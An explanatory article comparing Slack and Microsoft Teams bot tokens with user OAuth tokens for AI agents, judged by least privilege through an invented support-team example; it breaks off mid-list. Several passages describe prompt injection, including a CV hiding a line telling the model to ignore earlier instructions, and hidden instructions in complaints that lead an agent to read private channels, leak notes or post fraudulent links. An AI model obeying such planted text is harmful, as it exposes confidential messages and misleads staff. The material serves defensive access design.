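# Least-privilege access for AI agents in workplace apps: bot tokens and user OAuth tokens compared

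## What are bot tokens and user tokens, and what is least privilege?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. In workplace apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, those actions are mostly reading channels, searching and posting messages. To do any of this, an agent needs an access token, a string that a program presents to a service to prove what it is allowed to do. Anyone who has the string can usually use it. A bot token represents the app or agent itself. A user token lets an app act as a particular person, within limits that the person or an administrator has approved.

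Security engineers judge both types of token by the rule of least privilege, which says a person or program should have only the access its task requires. A token's type alone doesn't determine how well it meets this rule, because a bot token can have more access than any single employee, while a user token can be limited to one narrow permission.

### One request, from typed message to answer

Take a fictitious company whose Slack workspace has 300 public channels, open to any employee, and 80 private channels, open only to the people in them. Maya manages customer support there. She belongs to 12 of the private channels and has 150 direct-message conversations. Customers' complaints land in a public channel, #support-intake, and her team sorts them in a private one, #support-triage. She wants an agent that reads #support-intake and posts in #support-triage. (The figures are as invented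 as Maya is.)

According to Slack's help pages, people add an agent to a channel and then start it by mentioning it in a message. For example, Maya mentions the agent in #support-triage and asks for a summary of the morning's complaints. Slack passes her message to the agent's application, an ordinary program running on a server. The program assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will read. According to Slack's *Developing an agent*, it can also fetch earlier messages from the thread and choose which to include, so the model may read other people's words before it takes any action.

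The application also gives the model a description of each tool. A tool is one operation an agent can call, such as "read a channel" or "send a message". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model doesn't run anything itself. It outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the details (here, "read a channel" and #support-intake), and the application's code performs the operation. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers perform it instead. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

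Many applications get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that links language-model applications to outside data and tools (Model Context Protocol specification). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

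The token comes in when the application's code contacts Slack. To read a channel, the code calls an operation named conversations.history and sends two things with the call, the channel's identifier and the token. Slack's *conversations.history method* sets out the possible replies. A successful one has a field named "ok" set to true, followed by a batch of messages, 100 at most unless the caller asks for more. In a refusal "ok" is false and an error code gives the reason:

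- invalid_auth: Slack could not validate the token, or the request came from a network address that the rules forbid.
- missing_scope: the token lacks the permission that this operation needs.
- not_in_channel: the token has no access to that channel.

If the messages arrive, the model drafts a summary and outputs a second tool request to post it in #support-triage. The application also sends this request to Slack with a token, and Slack runs its checks again.

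The model doesn't need to see the token at any point in this sequence. It chooses an action, and the application attaches the token that determines whether the action succeeds. If the model picks the wrong channel, the request returns an error code when the token doesn't grant access to that channel, whereas a broader token would let the request return the channel's messages.

### How an app gets a token

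OAuth is the standard that lets a person or administrator grant an app limited access without sharing a password. People used to give apps their passwords, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. Apps had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than they needed. The owner could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, so the printing service never handles her password.

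In Slack the process, which Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* describes in detail, comes down to four steps.

1. The app requests access by sending the person to a Slack page along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The person consents. Slack then returns the person's browser to the app with a temporary code, which expires after ten minutes.
3. The app exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret of its own, so a thief who intercepts the code alone gets nothing.
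4. The app uses the token, attaching it to each request it makes.

Each permission on the list is a scope, a named permission attached to a token. For example, chat:write lets an app post messages, and channels:history covers messages in public channels that "your Slack app has been added to", according to Slack's *channels:history scope*. A scope therefore specifies a kind of action and a class of places, but not a particular channel such as #support-intake. A bot's access to a particular channel depends mostly on whether it is a member.

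Scopes in Slack also accumulate. If an app requests channels:history at its first installation and channels:read at a later one, its token has both. Removing a scope requires revoking the whole token and reinstalling the app, so an overly broad first request tends to stay in force.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting that party access to certain information. Slack's error codes show the difference. An `invalid_auth` error usually means that authentication failed. A `missing_scope` or `not_in_channel` error means that Slack recognised the token, but the token does not permit the request.

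OAuth doesn't fit this distinction neatly. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, points out that despite its formal name, the standard mainly passes access from one party to another, while the service that holds the data decides whether to allow each request. The service can check that a request carries the token of Maya's agent and that the token covers the operation, but the token can't prove that Maya wanted the operation. That gap matters much more with agents than it did with the printing service.

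### Whose identity the service records

A bot token and a user token can have scopes with the same names, and an app can get both through the same OAuth process. They differ in the identity the service attaches to each request.

Slack's *Tokens* describes bot tokens, which begin with xoxb-, as belonging to the app rather than to any employee. If Maya's agent posts a summary with its bot token, the post appears under the agent's own name. Slack says it prefers bot tokens in most cases because the app stays installed even after the employee who installed it leaves and loses their account.

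User tokens begin with xoxp- and represent a member of the workspace. A post the agent makes with Maya's user token appears as a post by Maya, and the agent can read what she can read, within the scopes granted. Slack issues a user token for the person who installs the app and for anyone else who later authorises it, so an agent serving forty people may hold forty of them. Slack's advice to developers, *Less Is More*, suggests keeping user tokens for actions that need to come from the person, such as reading that person's group direct messages.

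A Slack app can have both a bot token and a user token. The request for access lists bot scopes and user scopes separately, and the sample response in Slack's installation guide contains both a bot token (xoxb-) and a user token (xoxp-). Both come from OAuth, although the common term "user OAuth token" can suggest that bot tokens don't. You therefore can't tell whose identity an agent uses just from knowing that it "connects through OAuth".

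Microsoft makes the same distinction using different terms. A delegated permission lets an app act on behalf of a signed-in user, while an application permission lets it act as itself, with no user signed in. Microsoft's example is Files.Read.All, which exists in both forms. As a delegated permission, it lets an app read the files that the signed-in user can open. As an application permission, which generally only an administrator can grant, it lets the app read every file in the organisation. The app therefore has much broader access under its own identity in this example. In Slack, by contrast, an app using a bot token can read the history of only those conversations that the bot has joined. Any general claim that agents are safer with their own identity, or with a user's, has to account for both cases.

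### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. In the early 1970s, many people could use one computer at once, and their programs and files needed protection from one another. Saltzer and Schroeder, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered what designers had learned into eight principles. They included least privilege, revising it from a 1974 article.

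Their main reason was that limiting a program's privileges limits the damage it can do through an accident or error. They added that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused. They used an airline as one example of why users need different levels of access. A reservations clerk has to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. Printing the full passenger list is a job for the staff who board the flight, and the airline may want to keep it from reservations clerks so that a police request for the list goes to a suitable manager. They did not regard their principles as absolute. They thought a design that breaks one should be examined again, since there is sometimes a good reason for it.

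Slack gives developers much the same advice. An app that posts a daily summary to a channel needs chat:write but not channels:read, the permission to list channels. Slack's older bot tokens gave such an app more access than it needed, because they came with a single permission that bundled many together. Slack has since replaced it with separate scopes.

The daily-summary app is an easy case, though, because it does the same thing every day and its developer can list in advance everything it needs. Nobody can do that for an agent with the same confidence. As Ibrahim and Li observe, an agent works out its actions from the content it retrieves, the output of its tools and a changing context, so it can take actions that no one listed when choosing the scopes. The token, however, stays as it was when it was issued. This week Maya asks for a summary of the morning's complaints. Next week she may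 ask whether a certain customer has complained before, which could mean searching years of messages in channels that the agent has never joined. If the agent is given all of that access on the first day, it also has it while doing much smaller tasks.

The other strain comes from what agents read. A conventional program that copies complaints from one channel to another treats each complaint as data, but a language model doing the same job may follow instructions in the text.

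### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection happens when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model. He says the weakness arises because language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers solved by keeping commands and data apart. He doubts that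 anyone will find an equally complete solution for language models, and he advises designers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost. The user had not broken into anything, and the operating system had applied its rules correctly. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from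 two sources, the user and its own permission to write in the directory, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

David C applies Hardy's idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable". Tymshare could change its system to make the compiler state whose authority it was using. A model that reads a complaint in #support-intake has no comparably reliable way to tell Maya's wishes from the customer's. The customer has no account or token in the company's workspace, but the agent reading the complaint has a token.

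## How is a bot token confined to particular channels?

The damage a malicious complaint could do through Maya's agent depends on what the agent's token can reach. A Slack bot token's scopes determine which kinds of action it permits, and most of those actions also require the bot to be a member of the conversation. An administrator can therefore work out most of a bot's reach from its scopes and channel memberships. However, a few scopes weaken the membership requirement, and Microsoft Teams sets its boundaries around units larger than a channel.

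### Reading and posting as a member

Slack has four scopes for reading message history, one for each kind of conversation. The scope channels:history covers public channels, groups:history covers private channels, im:history covers one-to-one direct messages, and mpim:history covers group direct messages. A bot without groups:history can't read a private channel even if it belongs to that channel. With the scope, it can read only the private channels someone has added it to, according to Slack's *groups:history scope*.

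The same limit applies to public channels, even though any employee can open and read one. According to Slack's list of error codes, only user tokens can read a public channel without joining it. The bot cannot read a direct message between Maya and a colleague at all, because adding the bot would turn the exchange into a group conversation.

The rules for posting are a little looser. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* requires membership for private channels and group direct messages, and a new app can't post in every public channel by default. But a bot with chat:write can send a one-to-one message to anyone whose user ID it knows, without being added first, and Slack opens the conversation if none exists. Every message a person posts in a channel reaches the application with the author's ID attached, so an agent in only two channels can write privately to anyone who has posted in them.

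In Slack, channel membership also lets a bot read messages posted before it joined. A history request with no start or end date covers everything in the channel. If #support-intake has six years of messages, a bot added this morning can read all of them.

How fast a bot can read a channel's messages depends on who built the app. Slack allows an app that a company built for itself at least 50 history requests a minute, with up to 999 messages in each, although it recommends no more than 200. At 50 requests a minute with 999 messages each, the app could copy a channel of 200,000 messages in about four minutes. Since May 2025, new commercial apps from outside the Slack Marketplace, Slack's app store, have been limited to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. One of these apps would need more than nine days to copy the same channel. That might give someone time to notice, but the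 bot would still eventually get all the messages.

### What Maya's agent can reach

Suppose someone adds Maya's agent, as a bot, to #support-intake and #support-triage, and its token has channels:history and chat:write. The agent can post in both channels but can read only #support-intake, which is public. This is nearly all the task requires, but the agent couldn't fetch earlier messages from a thread in #support-triage. If Maya asked it there to "redo the summary above", it couldn't look up the summary.

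Adding groups:history solves this, and the agent can then read two of the company's 380 channels. It can't read the other 299 public channels or 79 private ones, or any of Maya's 150 direct-message conversations. If a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to fetch messages from the finance team's private channel, the model may well follow it and output the request, but Slack will reject the request because the bot isn't a member of that channel.

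However, scopes and membership can't express every restriction Maya might want. She wants the agent to post only in #support-triage, but the chat:write scope doesn't have separate versions for public and private channels, so a bot that belongs to one of each can post in both. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to copy the team's private notes from #support-triage into #support-intake, where all employees can read them. Slack would accept both the read and the post request because the token permits each.

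### Scopes that weaken the membership limit

Some scopes let a bot act in public channels that nobody has added it to, though none extends this access to private channels. Developers have ordinary reasons to request these scopes, but each one makes the bot's channel membership a less useful guide to what it can do.

The first is channels:join. Slack's *conversations.join method* lets a token join an existing conversation by itself, and Cisco's *Slack*, a reference page for automating the operation, lists channels:join as the required scope. A bot with this scope still has to be a member of a public channel to read its history, but it can make itself a member. Maya's agent could join all 300 public channels and read 301 in total, including #support-triage. The joins would be visible, though, because the bot would appear in each channel's member list.

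Plain, a company that sells customer-support software, has automated the process of adding its bot to Slack channels. Its *bulkJoinSlackChannels* describes an operation that makes the bot join every public channel whose name matches a rule, such as a particular prefix. This saves a support team with hundreds of customer channels from inviting the bot to each one, but it also means a channel's name can determine whether the bot gets in. A rule for names starting with "support-" would admit the bot to #support-intake, and also to a public channel that an employee had named #support-for-new-parents.

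The scope chat:write.public lets an app post in public channels that it hasn't joined. An app must request it together with chat:write, according to Slack's *chat:write.public scope*. With it, Maya's agent could post in 301 channels while reading only two. This suits a bot that sends announcements, but Maya's agent doesn't need it, and an attacker could use a successful prompt injection to make the agent post a fraudulent link in 299 more channels. Slack generally lets an app post several hundred messages a minute across a workspace, so the link could appear in every public channel within a minute or so.

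The chat:write.customize scope lets an app set the name and picture on its messages. Slack warns that this can make a post look as if a particular user wrote it, and its rules require that user's permission. But a bot token with this scope can post under the user's name and picture even without permission, so the scope removes one of the usual advantages of a bot token, that colleagues can see at a glance when software is posting.

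Search gives a bot its widest read access. Slack's `search:read.public` scope covers messages and files in all of a workspace's public channels. The user making the request must belong to the workspace but doesn't have to belong to the channels. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, bot tokens can have this scope too, but a bot's search must include a code that Slack supplies when a user messages or mentions the app. The agent therefore can't search on its own initiative, but once Maya has asked it something, it could find messages in a public channel even if Slack would refuse to give it that channel's history. The bot doesn't join the channel to search it, so it won't appear in the channel's member list.

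Commercial agents do request this scope. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review agent, lists search:read.public among its Slack agent's permissions, as a way to give the agent more context.

The table shows how each scope changes the reach of Maya's agent. In every row, the agent belongs to #support-intake and #support-triage, and has the channels:history, groups:history and chat:write scopes.

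| Additional scope | Channels it can read | Channels it can post in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| chat:write.public | 2 | 301 |
| channels:join | Up to 301, after joining them | Up to 301, after joining them |
| search:read.public | 2 in full, and 299 more through search | 2 |

A milder exception is channels:read, which gives basic information about all public channels in the workspace, whether or not the bot belongs to them (Slack's *channels:read scope*). It lets the app list those channels and their members but not read their messages.

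Companies can't always rely on Slack to catch a request for excessive access. When a developer submits an app to the Marketplace, Slack asks for a written justification of each scope and looks more closely at scopes that give broad access to messages, especially if the app uses AI. An app that Maya's company builds for its own use and never submits doesn't go through that review, so someone at the company has to read the scope list and ask why a complaints summariser needs to join channels.

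### Workflow tokens and borrowed visibility

Slack also has a short-lived type of bot token for workflows, which are automated series of steps that a person might start by clicking a link in a channel. This workflow token begins with xwfp-. Slack says it revokes the token 15 minutes after issuing it or when the step using it succeeds or fails, whichever happens first. The app can't renew the token.

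In one way this short-lived token can reach further than an ordinary bot token, because it sometimes gives access to a private channel that the bot doesn't belong to. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility", since the workflow temporarily borrows the access of the person who ran it. If the bot is already a member of the channel, it needs no such help. If it isn't, both of these conditions must hold:

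1. The person who started the workflow is a member of the channel.
2. The channel is either the one where the workflow started or one that someone selected from a list of channels in the workflow's form.

Suppose Maya starts a workflow in #support-triage, a private channel that the workflow's bot has never joined. Because she is a member and started the workflow there, the bot can see the channel during that run. If the workflow shows her a form and she selects another of her private channels to receive the results, the bot can see that one too. It can't see any of her other private channels. If a colleague who doesn't belong to #support-triage runs the same workflow, the bot can't see #support-triage.

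The borrowed access only lets the bot see the channel, as though the bot were a member. The workflow can't post as Maya or bypass the organisation's policies.

For a short task, this temporary access is closer to least privilege than ordinary membership, which continues until someone remembers to remove the bot. It also lets a person choose the channel. A hidden instruction in a complaint might cause the model to request access to a third private channel, but under Slack's two conditions the request would fail unless Maya had selected that channel or started the workflow there. The arrangement suits short jobs that a person starts, but an agent that has to watch #support-intake all day needs longer-lasting access.

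### Microsoft Teams grants access to a whole team

In Microsoft Teams, a team is a group of people with a set of channels. The closest equivalent to adding a Slack bot to a channel is resource-specific consent (RSC), which lets someone grant an app access to a single team, chat or meeting. In Microsoft's example, a person who owns two teams lets an app use the data of only one.

Before RSC, developers who wanted to read channel messages had to ask an administrator for access to the whole organisation's data. When Microsoft (2020) released RSC for general use, it promised that developers would no longer need "to beg an admin for access to the entire tenant", meaning the organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud services.

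The permission for reading channel messages under RSC is ChannelMessage.Read.Group. "Group" refers to the Microsoft 365 group behind each team, so the permission covers the messages in all of the team's channels. RSC can't be narrowed to one channel because consent applies to a resource, and a channel counts as part of its team. The resource types Microsoft lists are teams, chats (with their meetings) and users.

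Suppose Maya's company moved to Teams and her department had one team with nine channels. Her agent needs only two of them, but the ChannelMessage.Read.Group permission would let it read all nine. To limit its access, she could create a separate team with just those two channels and install the agent there.

The ChannelMessage.Read.Group permission may also cover private channels, which in Teams are open to only some of a team's members. A developer posting as Jesus GL (2026) on Microsoft's question-and-answer site reported that a bot with this permission could fetch messages from a team's private channels, but received new messages there as they were posted only if someone mentioned it. This is one developer's experience, but an administrator would be wise to test whether an app can read a team's private channels before assuming that it can't.

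A Teams bot normally receives only the messages that mention it. Microsoft's *Receive all conversation messages* explains that the RSC permission ChannelMessage.Read.Group lets a bot receive every message in a team's standard channels, which are open to the whole team. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their messaging apps, requests the permission so that it can receive all of these messages. OpenClaw's *Microsoft Teams manifest and permissions* notes that the permission applies only inside the team where the app is installed.

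Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who can grant this access. Reading channel messages under RSC requires an application permission, which the text of Microsoft's guide says only owners of the resource can grant. A table on the same page instead lists "a team owner or member" for a team, a member for a chat, and an organiser or presenter for a meeting. In practice, the answer also depends partly on how administrators have configured RSC across the organisation. In a team of 200 people, perhaps three could let an agent read all its channel messages if only owners can consent, compared with all 200 if members can too.

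In Teams, as in Slack, limiting a bot to certain channels doesn't stop it from contacting people directly. According to Microsoft's *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps*, a bot can message members of a team it belongs to, even if they have never used it, and can get their names and email addresses.

Some apps can also give themselves RSC permissions, much as a Slack bot with channels:join can add itself to channels. BigPanda sells an AI assistant that helps engineers deal with system failures, and *Microsoft Teams app permissions for AI Incident Assistant* lists a permission that lets the assistant install itself in meeting chats and grant itself the RSC permissions it needs there. This is understandable, since an engineer probably doesn't want to stop to set up an app during an outage. But once an administrator has approved that permission, the people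 in each chat no longer decide whether the assistant is added.

### When an app's own access covers the whole organisation

RSC lets developers avoid ChannelMessage.Read.All, but that permission still exists. As an application permission, it lets an app read the messages in every channel of the organisation, just as Files.Read.All does for files. If Maya's company had all its 380 channels in Teams, the app could read every one, including the 80 private channels. Maya belongs to 12 of the private channels, and it is unlikely that anyone in the company belongs to all 80.

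Newforma, which makes software for managing construction and design projects, requests this permission for a product that links Teams channels to projects. Newforma's *Microsoft Graph Permissions for the Channels Integration* describes how someone picks a channel and links it to a project. The permission covers all channels, so if the product reads only the linked ones, Newforma's software imposes that limit. Microsoft would not refuse a request for an unlinked channel, so a customer has to trust that Newforma's software is correct and that nobody steals its credentials.

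Such a broad permission does require stricter approval. According to Microsoft, only people in two senior administrator roles can consent to application permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365 data, and the company refuses to grant AI agents some of the riskiest ones. One careful decision by an administrator may be better than dozens of casual ones by team members. But if the administrator gets it wrong or an attacker later takes over the app, every channel is exposed.

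*Chat.Read.WhereInstalled*, an entry in an independent catalogue of Microsoft's permissions, describes an intermediate option for chats: an application permission that covers only chats where the associated Teams app is installed. An administrator approves the permission, and it then takes effect in each chat where the app is installed. This is similar to how Slack combines scopes with membership.

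Google's domain-wide delegation also gives an app more access than any one employee has. It uses a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator of Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, calendar and document tools, approves the service account for a list of scopes across the organisation. The app can then request a token to act as any user there by giving Google that user's email address, and the user doesn't have to consent.

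Each of the resulting tokens has the limits of a user token. If the scope is for reading email, a token for Maya opens only Maya's mailbox. But the application can also request tokens for the finance director, the chief executive and everyone else, so the service account's credential can open every mailbox in the organisation. Someone who looked only at the token in a single request would badly underestimate what the app could do. The scopes still limit the kind of data, so a service account approved only for calendars can't read email.

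### Who can widen a bot's reach

Slack won't give a bot messages from a private channel unless someone has added the bot to that channel, provided the bot lacks the scopes that weaken this restriction. This holds whatever the model requests, even if a hidden instruction prompted the request. The protection therefore depends on everyone who can add the bot rather than on the model's judgement.

According to Slack, a member can add an app to a channel through the "Agents & apps" tab in the channel's settings or just by mentioning the app in a message there. If someone in a private channel called #pay-review mentions Maya's agent to get a summary of a long thread, they probably think of this as asking one question. But if the agent has groups:history, it can now read everything ever posted in #pay-review, and it keeps that access after it answers.

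Over time, invitations can give a bot access to more channels than any of the people who invited it have. If ten department heads each add the agent to four private channels, with no overlap, it can read 40, while Maya can read 12. Nobody at the company decided to give the agent such broad access. Its scopes haven't changed since it was installed, so an administrator who checked only the scopes wouldn't see that its access had grown.

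By default, any member can add people to a private channel. Slack's *Limit channel invitations in an Enterprise organization* explains how owners, administrators and channel managers can reserve this ability for themselves. The setting is for inviting people, so an administrator should test whether it also stops members from adding apps. Removing the bot from #pay-review ends its access to the channel, but any messages the application has already copied to its own server stay there.

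With Slack's newer agent features, the list of channels an agent belongs to is a less complete guide to the information it has. In July 2026, Slack (2026) began to tell agent apps what a user has open when the user messages them, such as a channel, a direct message or a document. An app can also request a notification each time this changes. If Maya has #pay-review open while she writes to the agent, Slack may tell the agent's app that she is viewing that channel, although the announcement doesn't mention access to the messages in it.

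In August, Slack introduced Slack Code, which lets an agent create a channel for a larger task. The new channel carries over context from the conversation where the task began, and other employees can join it to review the work. An agent that creates such a channel from #support-triage could therefore reveal details of a private discussion to people who were never in it. Because the agent decides when a task warrants a new channel, the company can't control which channels the agent belongs to just by restricting who can invite it.

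## What does an agent gain when it holds a user's token?

A Slack bot gains access to channels mostly one invitation at a time. An agent with a user token can read whatever the user can read, within the token's scopes, from its first request and without any invitations. If Maya's agent held her token instead of its own, the number of conversations it could read might rise from two to 462.

### From two conversations to 462

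With a user token, Slack lets an app read every private conversation the person belongs to and all public ones, provided the token has the right history scopes. Suppose Maya grants her agent all four. The agent can then read 300 public channels (channels:history), 12 private channels (groups:history) and 150 direct-message conversations (im:history and mpim:history):

300 + 12 + 150 = 462

With a bot token and the right scopes, the agent could read only #support-intake and #support-triage. The user token also lets it read 460 other conversations that the task doesn't require. Removing scopes from the user token reduces the number of conversations the agent can read, but each removal cuts off many at once.

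| History scopes on Maya's token | Conversations the agent can read |
|---|---|
| All four | 462 |
| channels:history and groups:history | 312 |
| channels:history only | 300 |
| im:history and mpim:history | 150 |
| groups:history only | 12 |
| None | 0 |

The agent needs channels:history for #support-intake and groups:history for #support-triage, so the lowest total that includes both is 312. Each history scope covers a whole type of conversation and can't be limited to a single channel. A bot's memberships narrow its access within each type. With a user token, Maya's memberships count instead, and she can hardly leave 11 private channels just to keep an agent out of them. Leaving public channels wouldn't help, since her token can read public channels she has never joined.

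Slack's description of channels:history covers only public channels that the app has been added to, which is accurate for a bot token. With a user token, as Slack explains elsewhere, the same scope gives access to any public channel. An administrator could easily miss this difference and give an agent access to 300 channels while expecting to give it access to one.

In the table's last row, a user token with chat:write and no history scopes can post as Maya but can't fetch a channel's messages, so it can read less than her bot can.

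A developer can also mark some scopes as optional. Each person then chooses which to grant from those an administrator has approved in advance, and Slack requires the app to keep working without the rest. Maya could decline the two direct-message scopes, cutting the total from 462 to 312, but only if her agent's developer had made them optional.

### Posting under a person's name

A post made with Maya's user token appears as hers, so it also carries her authority. If the agent posts "Refund this customer in full" in #support-triage, her team sees a message from their manager and will probably act on it. If a bot posted the same message, someone would at least ask whether Maya had agreed.

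Maya may sometimes want an agent to write under her name, for example to draft and send routine replies that colleagues expect to come from her. For a daily summary, though, her name adds authority that the text doesn't need and makes the agent's mistakes look like hers.

### Slack's MCP server

Slack runs its own MCP server, which offers agents ready-made tools. According to Slack, the server lets outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity search messages and act on a person's behalf. The server's sign-in process issues user tokens, and each tool requires user scopes. An app can also have a bot token for talking with people inside Slack.

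Slack lists these scopes for the main tools:

| Tool | Scopes on the user token |
|---|---|
| Read a channel or thread | channels:history, groups:history, mpim:history, im:history |
| Search messages and channels | search:read.public, search:read.private, search:read.mpim, search:read.im |
| Send or schedule a message | chat:write |
| Create a conversation | channels:write, groups:write, im:write or mpim:write, depending on its type |
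| Read a person's profile and email address | users:read, users:read.email |
| Upload a file | files:write |

A developer who copied the whole first row into an app's settings would request access to all 462 of Maya's conversations. The server accepts at least 50 requests a minute to read channels, so an agent could fetch some messages from every conversation in under ten minutes.

Searching and reading use separate scopes, so withholding a read scope may still leave messages accessible through search. If Maya's agent had search:read.private but not groups:history, it couldn't fetch a private channel's history, but it could still find messages there by searching. Slack's *search:read.private scope* also requires people to consent inside Slack before an app can search their private channels, and they can withdraw that consent later.

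Slack also publishes a sample app that uses the server. Its user token starts with only two scopes, chat:write and canvases:write (canvases are Slack's shared documents), and developers add others for the tools they want. The code sends the person's token to OpenAI, whose model chooses the actions, so that OpenAI's systems can call the Slack server directly. It also sets the approval requirement to "never", so the tools run without anyone confirming each use. That setting is convenient for a demonstration, but a developer who reused the code for an agent that reads customers' complaints would need to reconsider it.

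Slack restricts which apps can connect to the server. Each app must be registered with a fixed identifier and must either appear in the Slack Marketplace or be an internal app, so a vendor can't ask Maya to connect an unlisted agent. Administrators can manage these apps through Slack's ordinary approval process. According to Slack, members of workspaces that don't require approval can install an app themselves after reviewing its permissions. Slack always requires approval on its Enterprise plans.

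These checks help a company keep out unknown apps. They do much less to limit what an approved app can access, since an administrator who accepts the four history scopes has accepted access to all 462 conversations.

### Delegated permissions in Microsoft Graph

With Microsoft's delegated permissions, an agent can access data only if the app has the permission and the signed-in person has the right to see the data. For example, the delegated permission ChannelMessage.Read.All lets the agent read messages only in channels that the person can read, so "All" does not mean every channel in the organisation.

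*Teams MCP*, a guide by the software company Unique to its MCP server for Teams, describes an agent connection that uses only delegated permissions. The nine permissions together let an agent list a person's teams and chats, read messages and send them. According to Unique, employees can approve eight of these themselves, but ChannelMessage.Read.All needs an administrator's consent because channel messages may contain sensitive material.

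In many organisations, employees can no longer approve Chat.Read, which lets an app read a person's one-to-one and group chats. It is one of the delegated permissions that Microsoft's default policy now stops employees from granting. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, a post on a blog about Microsoft 365, the first four restrictions took effect in August 2025 and covered files and SharePoint sites. Another 20 followed by the end of November, for email, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings. Microsoft later announced eight more, for contacts, tasks and information about people.

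There are reasons to require an administrator's approval even though a delegated permission can't give an app more access than the person has. Microsoft said it introduced the first restrictions because employees who let outside apps read files and sites can overexpose the organisation's content. The same reasoning applies to messages. Maya's chats contain what colleagues told her in confidence and what customers said about their contracts, and none of those people agreed to let her agent read it. If 200 employees each approve a different agent, the company also has 200 decisions that nobody has compared.

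The policy applies only to organisations that use Microsoft's managed consent settings, so a company with its own policy may still let employees approve Chat.Read. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) adds that people who had already approved an app could continue to use it. An agent that someone connected in early 2025 may therefore still have access that a new agent could get only through an administrator.

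The policy has also restricted reading messages more than sending them. The 24 restricted permissions that Topedia listed in November 2025 did not include ChatMessage.Send or ChannelMessage.Send, which let an app send messages as the user. Under that version, Maya would have needed an administrator's approval before an agent could read her chats, but she could have let it send messages in her name without that approval.

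### What the agent inherits from the person

The strongest reason to use a user token is that the agent can't read more than the person can. If an agent with Maya's token follows a hidden instruction to read the finance team's private channel, Slack blocks it because she isn't a member. The company doesn't need a separate rule for the agent because the channel's membership already limits access. A bot that has been invited to many channels may be able to read some that Maya can't.

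Changes to the person's access also apply to the agent at once. If Maya moves to the sales department and someone removes her from #support-triage, the agent's next attempt to read that channel with her token will fail. With a bot token, someone would also have to remember to remove the bot. But when a colleague adds Maya to a thirteenth private channel, the agent can read 463 conversations, including messages from years before she joined, even though nobody has approved new access for the agent.

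User tokens also let one agent give different people different answers. Suppose Maya and Tom, a salesman who doesn't belong to #support-triage, have each authorised the agent. Both ask it privately whether the company has promised a certain customer a refund. For Maya, it can find the support team's private discussion. For Tom, Slack refuses the same request, so the agent has to answer from the conversations he can see. A bot that belonged to #support-triage could retrieve the discussion for both of them, unless its developer had written code to check who was asking. (If Maya asks in a channel that Tom also reads, her token doesn't stop him from seeing the answer.)

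### More access than the task needs

People accumulate access because they do many jobs over many years. Some of Maya's 462 conversations might be about someone's illness, last year's pay negotiations or a project that ended before the agent existed. She needs some of that access for her own work, but an agent that summarises complaints needs none of it.

Limiting the agent to what the user can access therefore gives little protection when the sensitive material is the user's own. An instruction to open the finance team's channel fails if Maya, whose token the agent holds, has no access to it, but an instruction to search her direct messages for salaries could succeed if the token has im:history. The danger also varies with the employee. If the finance director connected the same agent with the same scopes, it could open the finance channel too. An administrator who reviewed only the list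 of scopes would see no difference between the two employees' agents.

Consent screens mostly describe categories of data and action without explaining what the app will use them for, which makes it harder for a person to notice that an agent is asking for too much. Microsoft says the key details on its consent screen are the permissions an app requires and information about its publisher. The Chat.Read permission appears as "Read your chat messages", followed by a sentence explaining that this covers one-to-one and group chats. A user would see the same words whether the agent was going to find one customer's complaint or build a profile of every colleague the user talks to.

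CodeRabbit tells users of its Slack agent that the permission wording on Slack's consent screen can be broader than the operation the agent performs. However, the token usually permits everything in that category, so a hidden instruction could make the agent use access its developer never planned to use.

Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* requires developers to give a reason for each type of access when Google reviews their apps, such as needing calendar data to display on a scheduling screen. Reviewers can then suggest a narrower scope. A stated reason is more useful than a category name, but it is easier to judge for a calendar screen than for an agent that might receive almost any request.

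### A user token for a single file

A user token can give an agent narrow access. For example, Google Drive's drive.file scope covers only the files and folders that a person opens or creates with the app. Google recommends it over scopes that cover a person's whole Drive because it lets people choose which files to share with the app.

Suppose Maya can open 2,000 files in Drive, and she wants her agent to check complaints against the company's refund rules, which are in one document. The process could work like this:

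1. The app opens the Google Picker, a window that works much like the "open file" window on a computer.
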